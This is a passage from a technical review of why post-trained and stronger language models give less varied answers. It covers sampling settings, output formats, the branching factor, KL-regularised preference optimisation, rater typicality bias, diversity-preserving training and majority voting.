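Dai and Fan (2026) had the same limit in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, which tested how long a row of identical items 205 models could count correctly. When they repeated part of the test on ten of these models, nine offered no control over temperature, and they set the tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to zero for comparison. If a study asks for a temperature of 0.3, some of its models may therefore run at 0.3 and others at whatever their providers have chosen. The models running at their providers' settings could look more or less varied than they would at 0.3.

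Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all variation either. *ReasonBENCH* found this for reasoning strategies, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found it for agents, whose scores always varied between runs at least as much at zero as at a higher temperature. For Qwen3-32B with a simple agent program called nano-agent, the spread in scores rose from 0.7% at a temperature of 0.6 to 1.2% at zero.

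The required reply format can also affect how varied the answers are. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, used 31 short prompts such as "Name a tree", asking for a one-word answer first in ordinary chat and then in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Each model answered each prompt four times. For "Pick a word", the share of all the models' answers that were "serendipity", the most common answer, rose from 41% in chat to 64% in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36.

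Most of this change was in how much the models agreed with one another. Parikh's main measure, surprisal, is high when a model gives answers that the other models rarely give. It fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits on average. Each model's own answers became only slightly less varied. The number of different answers in four samples fell from about 1.7 to about 1.6, or from 0.42 to 0.39 per sample.

Changing the output format can change a model's answer without changing how varied its answers are. Asked to name a fruit, GPT-5.6 Terra said mango in all twenty attempts in chat and apple in all twenty in JSON, so the answer variance was zero in both formats. For a few models, the answers also became less varied. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 0.56 different answers per sample to 0.42.

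The effect depends on the format. Asking for XML, another data format, made the models' answers more alike by about as much as asking for JSON did. YAML and CSV had no clear effect across the full set of prompts, and asking for square brackets around the answer made answers slightly less alike. Forcing the output to be valid JSON added almost nothing to the effect of asking for JSON. Parikh thinks the effect comes more from training models to use tools, which often involves JSON or XML, than from the text they originally learned from, though the experiment cannot separate the two.

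These prompts have no right answer, so the results do not show how much a format would change the variance of a benchmark score. But they are a reason to be cautious about the LeetCode comparison above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to return its code through a forced tool call, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had to return JSON and had a longer output limit. These differences could explain some of the gap in their rerun variance.

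### The branching factor

A comparison at equal accuracy avoids the arithmetic, because two models with the same score on the same test must have the same standard error. Yang and colleagues provide the main one. Their study also measures how widely a model spreads its probability as it writes, using the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. They define it as

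$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{L}\right)$$

where H is the entropy of the whole response, measured with natural logarithms, and L is its length in tokens. If a model always has two equally likely next tokens, the branching factor is 2. If one token has a 90% chance and another has 10%, it is about 1.4, and if the next token is always certain, it is 1. Small differences add up over a response. A branching factor of 2 over ten tokens corresponds to 1,024 equally likely responses, while a factor of 1.2 corresponds to about six.

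The researchers compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, news writing, stories, writing with banned words, and prompts made of random strings. The aligned versions had been through both SFT and preference optimisation, and each stage's contribution differs between models. The researchers sampled fifty responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, leaving out the least likely tokens. The aligned models' branching factors were two to five times lower than the base models', and could be ten times lower at the start of a response, at about 1.2 instead of 12.

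To rank the possible causes, the researchers varied alignment, model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt one at a time, and measured the average change in the branching factor. On every task, alignment accounted for about 80% or more of the combined effect of all four. Model size mattered much less, and was among the next most important factors only on the multiple-choice and news tasks.

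This counts seriously against the idea that greater capability by itself concentrates a model's probability. But the ranking covers only one developer's models, with sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and a wider range of sizes might have given size a larger share. The branching factor also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Llama 2 and Llama 3 divide text differently, so the estimate for model generation is less reliable than the one for alignment.

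Some narrowing happens without alignment. The branching factor tends to fall as a response goes on, in base models as well as aligned ones, even when the prompt is a random string. To test why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. They conclude that the branching factor falls as the context fills with the model's own text, and that alignment lowers the starting level and makes the early fall steeper.

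They also tried to produce the effect of alignment without training. Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of each response, but whenever its prediction of the next token was uncertain, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word. These words were mostly needed near the beginning, and they lowered the base model's branching factor considerably. The researchers suggest that alignment may mainly steer a model towards less varied continuations it had already learned, for example by making it open with "Sure".

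### Two models with the same accuracy

Llama-3-70B and its Instruct version, the pair described earlier, had almost the same accuracy on MMLU science questions, but their standard deviations for single answers were 27.8 and 16.4. These figures must describe the typical spread on individual questions, because a whole score near 78% on 200 questions would have a standard deviation between runs of at most about 2.9 points if the answers were independent.

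If that is right, squaring them gives a within-question variance of 0.077 for the base model and 0.027 for the Instruct model. The total variance, P(1−P), is about 0.17 for both, so roughly 45% of the base model's variance came from changing answers to the same question, compared with 16% for the Instruct model. Both would have a standard error of 2.9 points for a single run, but between reruns the base model's score would typically move by about 2.0 points and the Instruct model's by about 1.2.

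The score arithmetic therefore explains the standard errors but cannot explain the difference in variation. The Instruct model's results must also have been more sharply divided between questions. Since its average hardly changed, it must have become more reliable on questions it already tended to get right and more reliably wrong on others.

The match in accuracy depends on the sampling settings. The researchers measured these figures at a temperature of 0.6, with the least likely tokens left out. When they raised the temperature to 1 and allowed every token, the base model's score fell to 63.5% and the Instruct model's only to 75.9%, a gap that would make the two models an unfair test of the arithmetic.

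The same comparison included four other models. Two are distillations, Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. The last column is an estimate from the same calculation as above.

| Model | Accuracy | Branching factor | Standard deviation for single answers | Share of variance within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | – | 1.23 | 14.3 | – |
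| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 1.28 | 16.4 | 16% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 1.31 | 27.8 | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 1.23 | 27.1 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 1.31 | 31.5 | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 1.35 | 36.4 | 53% |

Models with the same branching factor can have very different standard deviations, although Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor. The two distillations both have a branching factor of 1.23, but the smaller one's standard deviation is nearly twice as large. The base version of Llama-3-70B and the Instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B both have a branching factor of 1.31, but their standard deviations differ by almost four points. Something that goes with size must matter as well, and greater accuracy is the obvious candidate.

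Across the six models, the correlation between branching factor and standard deviation is about 0.72. With so few models, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in ten. Among the five models with an accuracy figure, accuracy predicts standard deviation better than branching factor does, with correlations of −0.84 and 0.57 respectively.

The branching factor might predict answer variance poorly because it counts every uncertain token, including those that affect only the wording. It rises when a model gives two synonyms similar probabilities, even though the answer is the same with either word. It can also be close to 1 while answers vary widely, if the model is nearly certain of every word except the one that decides the answer. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor did not consistently track the variety of wording in the responses either.

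Two of the six models have equal accuracy but different variation, which shows that accuracy does not determine how much a model's answers vary. The two Llama pairs also suggest that post-training lowers variation by more than the change in accuracy accounts for. In the 8B pair, accuracy rose by nine points, but the estimated share of variance within questions still fell from 53% to 43%.

We can't tell from these results how large this effect usually is, because all six models are built on Llama, so they are not independent cases, and the test used only 200 questions from one benchmark. We also can't separate the effect of the branching factor from the effects of size and accuracy. To do that, researchers would need many pairs of models from different developers, matched for accuracy and sampled at the same settings.

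## The case that preference optimisation narrows what models say

The post-training that made the Llama models less varied included both SFT and preference optimisation. One reason to suspect preference optimisation in particular is that the RLHF and DPO objectives both push a model to put most of its probability on the responses raters favour, even when the preference is slight.

### What the training aims for

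Suppose a reward model scores each response a language model could give to a prompt. If training maximised only the average reward, the ideal model would give the highest-scoring response every time. Ties would not preserve variety either. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a model that always gives one of several equally good responses gets as much reward as a model that varies among them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* calls this narrowing to a single response "distribution collapse", and treats it as a flaw in using standard reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models.

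Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was after SFT. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they move apart. If π(y) is the probability of a response under the model in training, and π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, training maximises

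$$J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The two sums combine into one:

$$J = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The lower part of the fraction is not yet a set of probabilities, because it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total over all responses, Z, gives a distribution π*, and the objective becomes

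$$J = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same whatever the model does. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β, a response's probability is proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). DPO has the same optimum.

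*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this formula to prove that the penalty prevents collapse, meaning that every response the reference model could give keeps some probability. That guarantee is weak because a response could keep a probability of only one in a million and almost never appear.

### How a small majority becomes near-certainty

RLHF usually turns raters' choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two responses' rewards is the log of the odds that raters prefer the first. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the rewards differ by log 1.5, about 0.41. With β at 0.1, training divides that difference by 0.1, which raises the odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The first answer then gets 98% of the two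 answers' combined probability.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result. If a share p of raters prefers a response to its only rival, its probability at the optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{ref}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the tenth and the hundredth power. For two answers that start out equally likely, the formula gives these probabilities for the majority's choice:

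| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At a β of 1, the model's answers would match the raters' views in proportion. At the values developers use, a minority view almost disappears. Even if raters were split nearly evenly on a trivial choice, such as which of two synonyms to use, the optimal model could still choose one word nearly every time.

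The starting probabilities do little to prevent this narrowing. If the reference model gave the first answer only 10% of the time, the 60% majority would still raise that share to about 86% at a β of 0.1.

The derivation assumes that raters disagree because they want different things. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, a preference dataset they use, and that much of this is probably random error. Where it is, amplifying the majority's preference removes noise, as majority voting does. But the formula amplifies that preference whether or not the majority is right. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question, training pushes the model towards 98% accuracy, and its answers vary less because they are better. If the same share prefer a confident mistake, the answers become just as consistent but are nearly always wrong.

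### Why the target usually has a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, asked what a model would look like if training solved the problem perfectly. They compare any two responses at the optimum by taking the ratio of their probabilities, which removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

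When β is small, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe that value of β as common, though it is well below the range Slocum and colleagues give. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

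A stronger penalty favours whatever the reference model already preferred, so it does not necessarily restore variety. In one simulation, a response with a reward of 0.75 starts out nearly seven times as likely as another with a reward of 1. They end up equally likely only if β, the strength of the penalty, is about 0.13. A higher β leaves the lower-reward response more likely, while a lower β favours the other, making it about ten billion times as likely at 0.01. A developer would have to choose β very precisely to keep both, and the right value would differ from one pair of responses to the next.

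When two responses earn equal rewards, the exponential term is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is the normal case in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If a model initially uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, the ideal trained model does the same. Training removes wrong answers without favouring any correct one, so it doesn't make rare correct answers more common relative to the others. GX-Chen and colleagues call the target single-peaked in this case because reference models often heavily favour one correct answer from the start.

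In practice, training can narrow a model's answers further than the optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Most settled on 1, which the model already favoured. The formula cannot explain a run that settled on 2, because equal rewards should never reverse the model's original preference.

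*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this kind of result arises because maximising average reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes. It adds that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that a common outcome receives a smaller reward than an equally good rare one.

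GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good responses to which the reference model assigns low probability, just enough to make all good responses equally probable at the optimum. With this change, many runs of the number test produced 1 and 2 about equally often and were correct as often as runs with ordinary training. Results were more mixed when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts. Two ordinary methods lowered the diversity of meaning from 0.220 to about 0.19 but raised the variety of word sequences. The new method raised that variety further, and one version increased the average number of distinct kinds of answer from 4.0 to 4.6, but neither version restored the lost diversity of meaning.

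### Raters' taste for the familiar

Majority amplification needs raters who prefer one response to another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a way for variety to fall even among responses of equal quality. They draw on psychological research which finds that people tend to like text that is familiar, predictable and easy to process. If raters share this tendency, which the researchers call typicality bias, the reward contains two parts:

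$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{ref}(y)$$

Here u(y) is how useful the response really is, and α is the strength of the bias. The probability of a response under the reference model stands in for how typical it is, because that model learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

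The last term is the same for all equally useful responses, so it cancels. Their relative probabilities then depend only on the reference distribution raised to a power greater than one, which shifts probability from less likely responses to more likely ones.

Suppose a reference model gives one of two equally good jokes 70% of the time and the other 30%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the power is 3. Cubing the two shares gives 0.343 and 0.027, and dividing each by their sum gives 93% and 7%. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one third, except that it applies to whole responses and training builds it into the model. A better reward model would not help, because it would learn the raters' bias more accurately.

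Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then measured how likely each response was under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. Raters tended to find the more likely response more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful than the other was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in likelihood was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. The estimates of α fell to between 0.46 and 0.49 when the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

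The pattern also appeared in four other preference datasets, tested with 2,500 pairs from each and five smaller base models. The base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of those datasets, so the pattern is not entirely a human bias.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence of how much that preference narrows a model. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for better writing. The estimates of α also use the average likelihood per token, while the formula uses the likelihood of the whole response. For responses of 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of only 0.0057. With β at 0.1, the power would be about 1.06, which would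 turn a 70/30 split into 71/29. With β at 0.01, the power would be about 1.6. The cube in the example above is therefore an illustration, not a measured value.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover the variety by changing the prompt, for example by asking for five jokes, each with a probability, instead of one. In a poem-writing test on Tülu 3 70B, this kept diversity at around 30% after DPO, compared with 10.8% when they asked for one poem at a time and 45.4% for the base model. The model evidently retained much of its original variety, even though it no longer showed in ordinary use. However, this does not show that typicality bias caused the narrowing, since asking for several different responses would encourage variety in any model. When people rated the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, asking for a plain list raised the average from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised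 it only to 3.01.

### SFT and RLHF compared

If the mechanisms above are at work, a model's answers should become less varied during preference optimisation itself. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran an early controlled test of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023; published at ICLR 2024). They compared models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA before and after RLHF. The RLHF model started from the SFT model, so the two differed only in the reinforcement learning stage.

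The models were tested on summarisation and following instructions. For summarisation, the researchers used about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries for SFT, and about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries for the reward model. They set β to 0.05. At that value, a 60% majority would get over 99.9% of the probability at the optimum. For following instructions, they used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project, trained in much the same way.

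To measure diversity, they sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1 and compared them in three ways. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words, correcting for length. They used numerical representations of meaning to measure how similar the responses were. They also used a separate model to check how often sentences from different responses contradicted or implied one another.

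RLHF substantially reduced the diversity of responses to the same prompt. It also made responses to different prompts more alike on some measures, but this effect was smaller. RLHF still produced better responses than SFT, as judged by GPT-4. This advantage held on unfamiliar material, such as news articles for models trained to summarise Reddit posts, and tended to grow as the material became less familiar.

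This is strong evidence that RLHF can narrow output diversity, because the comparison isolates that stage of training. It is weaker evidence about answer variance, since summaries and chat responses have no single final answer to compare. Because quality also improved, it is unclear how much of the lost variety consisted of poor responses.

A later paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished responses, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. SFT can also remove much of the variety before preference optimisation begins. In the Tülu 3 poem test, diversity fell to 20.8% after SFT and then to 10.8% after DPO. Kirk and colleagues left open whether the trade-off between quality and diversity was fundamental or a fault of current methods.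 Researchers have since tested this by changing the preference stage.

### Training that tries to keep variety

If ordinary preference optimisation causes the narrowing, a version designed to preserve variety should reduce it. Slocum and colleagues built one by splitting the KL penalty in two. One part rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, and the other discourages responses that the reference model finds unlikely. Ordinary training gives both parts the same weight, β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives more weight to the part that rewards spread. If T is the ratio of that weight to the other, the optimum is

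$$\pi_{soft}(y) \propto \pi^*(y)^{1/T}$$

T acts as a temperature for whole responses. In the earlier example, where a 60% majority led to 98%, a T of 2 would give 88% and a T of 10 would bring it back to 60%. Ordinary temperature adjusts one token at a time, so an unlikely token early on can degrade the rest of the response. Adjusting whole responses preserves their ranking by likelihood.

The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and with Soft Preference Learning on the same preference data. They compared the methods on nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine, and on six it beat every sampling method they tried. The quality of Soft Preference Learning's output eventually fell as T increased, but the text stayed mostly readable, while DPO at temperature 1.4 produced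 many non-words.

They also tested mathematics, using Mistral-7B models trained with SFT and then either ordinary DPO or Soft Preference Learning. The models attempted each of 200 GSM8K problems and 200 problems from MATH, a harder benchmark, 128 times. They measured performance by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, but Soft Preference Learning overtook it on hard problems when the models had many attempts. On the hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning was 10% ahead at 128 attempts and needed only 84 to match DPO's result at 128. Part of the reason was that 30% to 40% of DPO's solutions at that point were duplicates.

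The mathematics results only partly support the narrowing explanation. Changing the preference stage produced more varied solutions, as one would expect if that stage had removed them. But DPO was substantially more accurate on a single attempt at easier problems, so concentrating the model's probability evidently moved it towards correct answers on those problems.

The multiple-choice results fit the narrowing explanation better. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the researchers compared the probability each model gave its chosen option with how often it was right. The model was more overconfident after DPO than after SFT. Soft Preference Learning reduced the overconfidence while keeping accuracy about the same, and higher settings brought overconfidence below its level before preference training. With T slightly above 1, accuracy was a little higher than with DPO.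 A less confident model of equal accuracy should give more varied answers when sampled, so the extra consistency from DPO in this test did not reflect better knowledge. The researchers did not sample repeated answers to confirm this.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* keeps DPO's formula but changes which responses the model compares. Ordinary DPO usually trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one. Lanchantin and colleagues instead train it to prefer the most unusual of the good responses to the most common of the bad ones, so it learns to favour responses that are both good and unusual.

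The researchers first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation, in JSON. Before further training, the model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The table shows the average share of distinct names, cities and occupations among valid outputs from 10,000 attempts. Online training generates new responses during training, and a separate reward model provides the quality score.

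| Model | Distinct attributes | Valid outputs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| Online Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

Online training with the new method produced over six times as many distinct attributes as online DPO, with no loss of quality. The small fall in variety under ordinary DPO may not be real, because the number of valid outputs more than doubled and a larger sample contains more repeats. Sample size cannot explain the fall under online DPO, which produced about 850 distinct values per attribute from nearly 10,000 valid outputs, while the original model produced about 1,100 from fewer than half as many. The DPO runs rewarded all valid outputs equally, whatever the name or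 city, so this is another case in which real training narrowed a model even though its rewards did not favour any valid answer over another.

In another test, models listed five words for a story with a given title. One version of the new method produced lists that were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. Its lists were 13.6% more diverse than the original Llama model's and scored 39.6% higher on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 responses from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and 11 of the responses included "witness". The new method produced 58 different words with the same average quality score.

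When models wrote full stories from these words, quality fell gradually as diversity rose. Lanchantin and colleagues show that preference training need not make creative responses uniform. They did not test accuracy, so their results don't show whether such training can keep answers varied without making them worse.

### From narrower models to stronger ones

These studies make a good case that ordinary preference optimisation narrows the range of a given model's answers, but they do not explain why a stronger model's answers vary less than a weaker one's. The formula for the optimum contains the reference model, the rewards and β, but no term for capability. For preference optimisation to explain the difference, one of those three would have to change as models improve, or stronger models would have to receive more of this training.

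Some evidence suggests that the effect grows with model size. Zhang and colleagues found that raters' choices tended to agree more closely with the likelihoods of larger base models. Asking for several responses with probabilities also increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as in their smaller counterparts. But both findings have other explanations, since larger base models' likelihoods may track writing quality better, and larger chat models may be better at following an unusual instruction. The experiments that isolate the preference stage cannot show whether the effect grows with size, because they mostly used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and varied the training rather than the size.

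Identical training could also leave a stronger model with less varied answers than a weaker one because its reference model's answers varied less to begin with. Suppose a weaker reference model answers a question correctly 55% of the time and a stronger one 90%, and there is only one possible wrong answer. If training cubes each model's answer probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, the weaker model will be correct 65% of the time and the stronger one 99.9%. Two answers from the weaker model would then agree 54% of the time, up from about 50%, while two from the stronger model would agree 99.7% of the time, up from 82%. Preference optimisation would have widened the gap in agreement, but the gap would originate in the stronger reference model's greater accuracy.

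## The case that better models vary less because they reason better

If a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, a model that is right more often will also give the same answer more often. The rise in accuracy is then enough to explain the drop in variance, without any narrowing from training.

### Scattered mistakes

Suppose a question has one right answer and ten wrong ones, and a model that makes a mistake is equally likely to give any of the ten. If a is the chance that the model is right, each wrong answer has a probability of (1−a)/10. The entropy of its answers, in bits, is

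$$H = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{10}$$

A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely answers has two. At 50% accuracy, the first term is 0.5 and the second is 2.16, so the entropy is about 2.7 bits. At 90% accuracy, the terms are 0.14 and 0.66, so the entropy is 0.8 bits. The table compares this model with one that makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong.

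| Accuracy | Entropy, ten wrong answers | Two answers agree | Entropy, one wrong answer | Two answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.46 bits | 9% | 0.47 bits | 82% |
| 50% | 2.66 bits | 28% | 1.00 bits | 50% |
| 70% | 1.88 bits | 50% | 0.88 bits | 58% |
| 90% | 0.80 bits | 81% | 0.47 bits | 82% |
| 99% | 0.11 bits | 98% | 0.08 bits | 98% |

If a model can make ten equally likely mistakes, the entropy of its answers falls as accuracy rises above one in eleven. If only one mistake is possible, entropy rises until accuracy reaches 50% and then falls, so a model that is right 10% of the time is as consistent as one that is right 90% of the time. At high accuracy, the distribution of mistakes hardly affects entropy because there are so few mistakes.

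Wrong answers to arithmetic problems are likely to vary, because a calculation can go wrong at any step and different mistakes usually lead to different numbers. Correct solutions reach the same number even when the model takes the steps in a different order. On the karate problem, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's wrong answers included 10, 9 and 1.

### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, a 2022 paper from Google, hypothesizes that correct lines of reasoning, even very different ones, agree on the answer more often than incorrect ones do. The paper uses this idea to justify majority voting over worked solutions.

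In one of the paper's examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far apart the stops were. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

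Voting among 40 sampled solutions per problem raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. It raised the accuracy of LaMDA-137B, an older Google model, from 17.1% to 27.7%. PaLM was a base model, so its correct answers clustered without any preference optimisation.

Voting can succeed even when most attempts fail. If a model is right 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over ten wrong answers, 40 attempts will give the right answer about 12 votes and each wrong answer about 3. If every mistake is the same, the wrong answer gets about 28 votes and wins. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, as the number of votes grows, the chance that a correct answer beats a given wrong one approaches 100% if the model is more likely to give the correct answer, and zero if it is more likely to give the wrong one. PaLM's most common answer was wrong on about a quarter of the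 GSM8K problems, so mistakes do not always scatter widely enough for voting to work.

Wrong answers scattered widely in an experiment with AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems. *TR-ICRL* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model's answers for matching its own majority answer. That majority answer was right only 16.56% of the time, yet 71.71% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and rightly went unrewarded. If every problem contributed the same number of answers, about two thirds of the answers to problems with a wrong majority were wrong answers that differed from that majority. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary much more than on a four-option test, which has only three wrong options per question.

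Reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards often recovers most of the benefit of training with verified answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, 2026) offers one explanation. In five models, wrong majority answers to different prompts pushed the model's weights in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancelled out across a batch. Such training can therefore work even when many of the majority answers are wrong, so its success need not mean that they are usually right.

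Base models also tend to answer more consistently on questions they are more likely to get right, even though they have had no preference optimisation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions. When base models answered directly, the share of samples that gave the most common answer roughly matched the chance that this answer was right, even in models with a billion parameters or fewer. However, the match broke down on mathematics when the base models reasoned before answering, so reasoning is unlikely to cause it.

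*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) also reports that, on short factual questions, the answers each tested model gave more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the frequency of the most common answer to a question roughly matched the accuracy of such answers. If training had narrowed o1-preview's answers without regard to correctness, its most common answers should have been more frequent than they were accurate.

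### Mistakes as a source of variety

If much of a base model's variety comes from mistakes, its wrong responses should differ from one another more than its right ones do. In *Know Thy Reasoner*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 1,000 of the hardest problems in DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems. They sampled up to 32 responses per problem from base, instruct and RLVR versions of several models, about 260,000 responses in all.

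The researchers represented the meaning of each response numerically and measured the spread of responses to each problem as their typical distance from the average. A spread of zero would mean that all the responses had the same representation.

| Model family | Base, all responses | Base, correct | Base, incorrect | Instruct, all responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
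| OLMo-3 7B | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Nemotron-3 30B | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Incorrect responses varied more than correct ones in all three base models, and the gap was by far the largest in Nemotron. In the Qwen and OLMo instruct models, correct and incorrect responses varied about equally. A second measure, which estimates the effective number of distinct responses, gave similar results.

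These results support the view that some of the variety a model loses in post-training consists of mistakes. They do not support the claim that all of it does, because the base models' correct responses were more varied than the instruct models' responses, correct and incorrect combined. The spread is measured over the full text of each solution, so it captures output diversity, not answer variance. Part of the gap between correct and incorrect responses may come from problem difficulty, since a model's correct responses come mostly from easier problems and its incorrect ones from harder problems.

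The less varied models were also not always better at these problems. OLMo's base version solved 85% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 68% for its instruct version. The figures were 90% and 91% for Qwen, and 93% and 50% for Nemotron, but Choraria and colleagues attribute the Nemotron instruct model's low score to responses that reached the length limit.

### Reasoning and reliable recall

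A cleaner test compares the same model with its reasoning switched on and off, because training cannot then explain the difference. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* on 13 models, with questions about 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as where the band Oasis played their first show. They asked each question eight times at a temperature of 1, with and without "thinking", the text a model writes to work towards an answer before giving it.

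Thinking could raise accuracy in two ways that have opposite effects on how much answers vary. It could make the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. A model that was wrong on all eight attempts at a question might get it right twice. Or thinking could help the model recall a fact it has stored, so that it answers correctly nearly every time.

To separate the two, the researchers calculated the share of questions a model gets right at least once in eight attempts, at least twice, and so on. More varied sampling could raise the share answered correctly at least once, but it could not by itself raise the share answered correctly seven or eight times.

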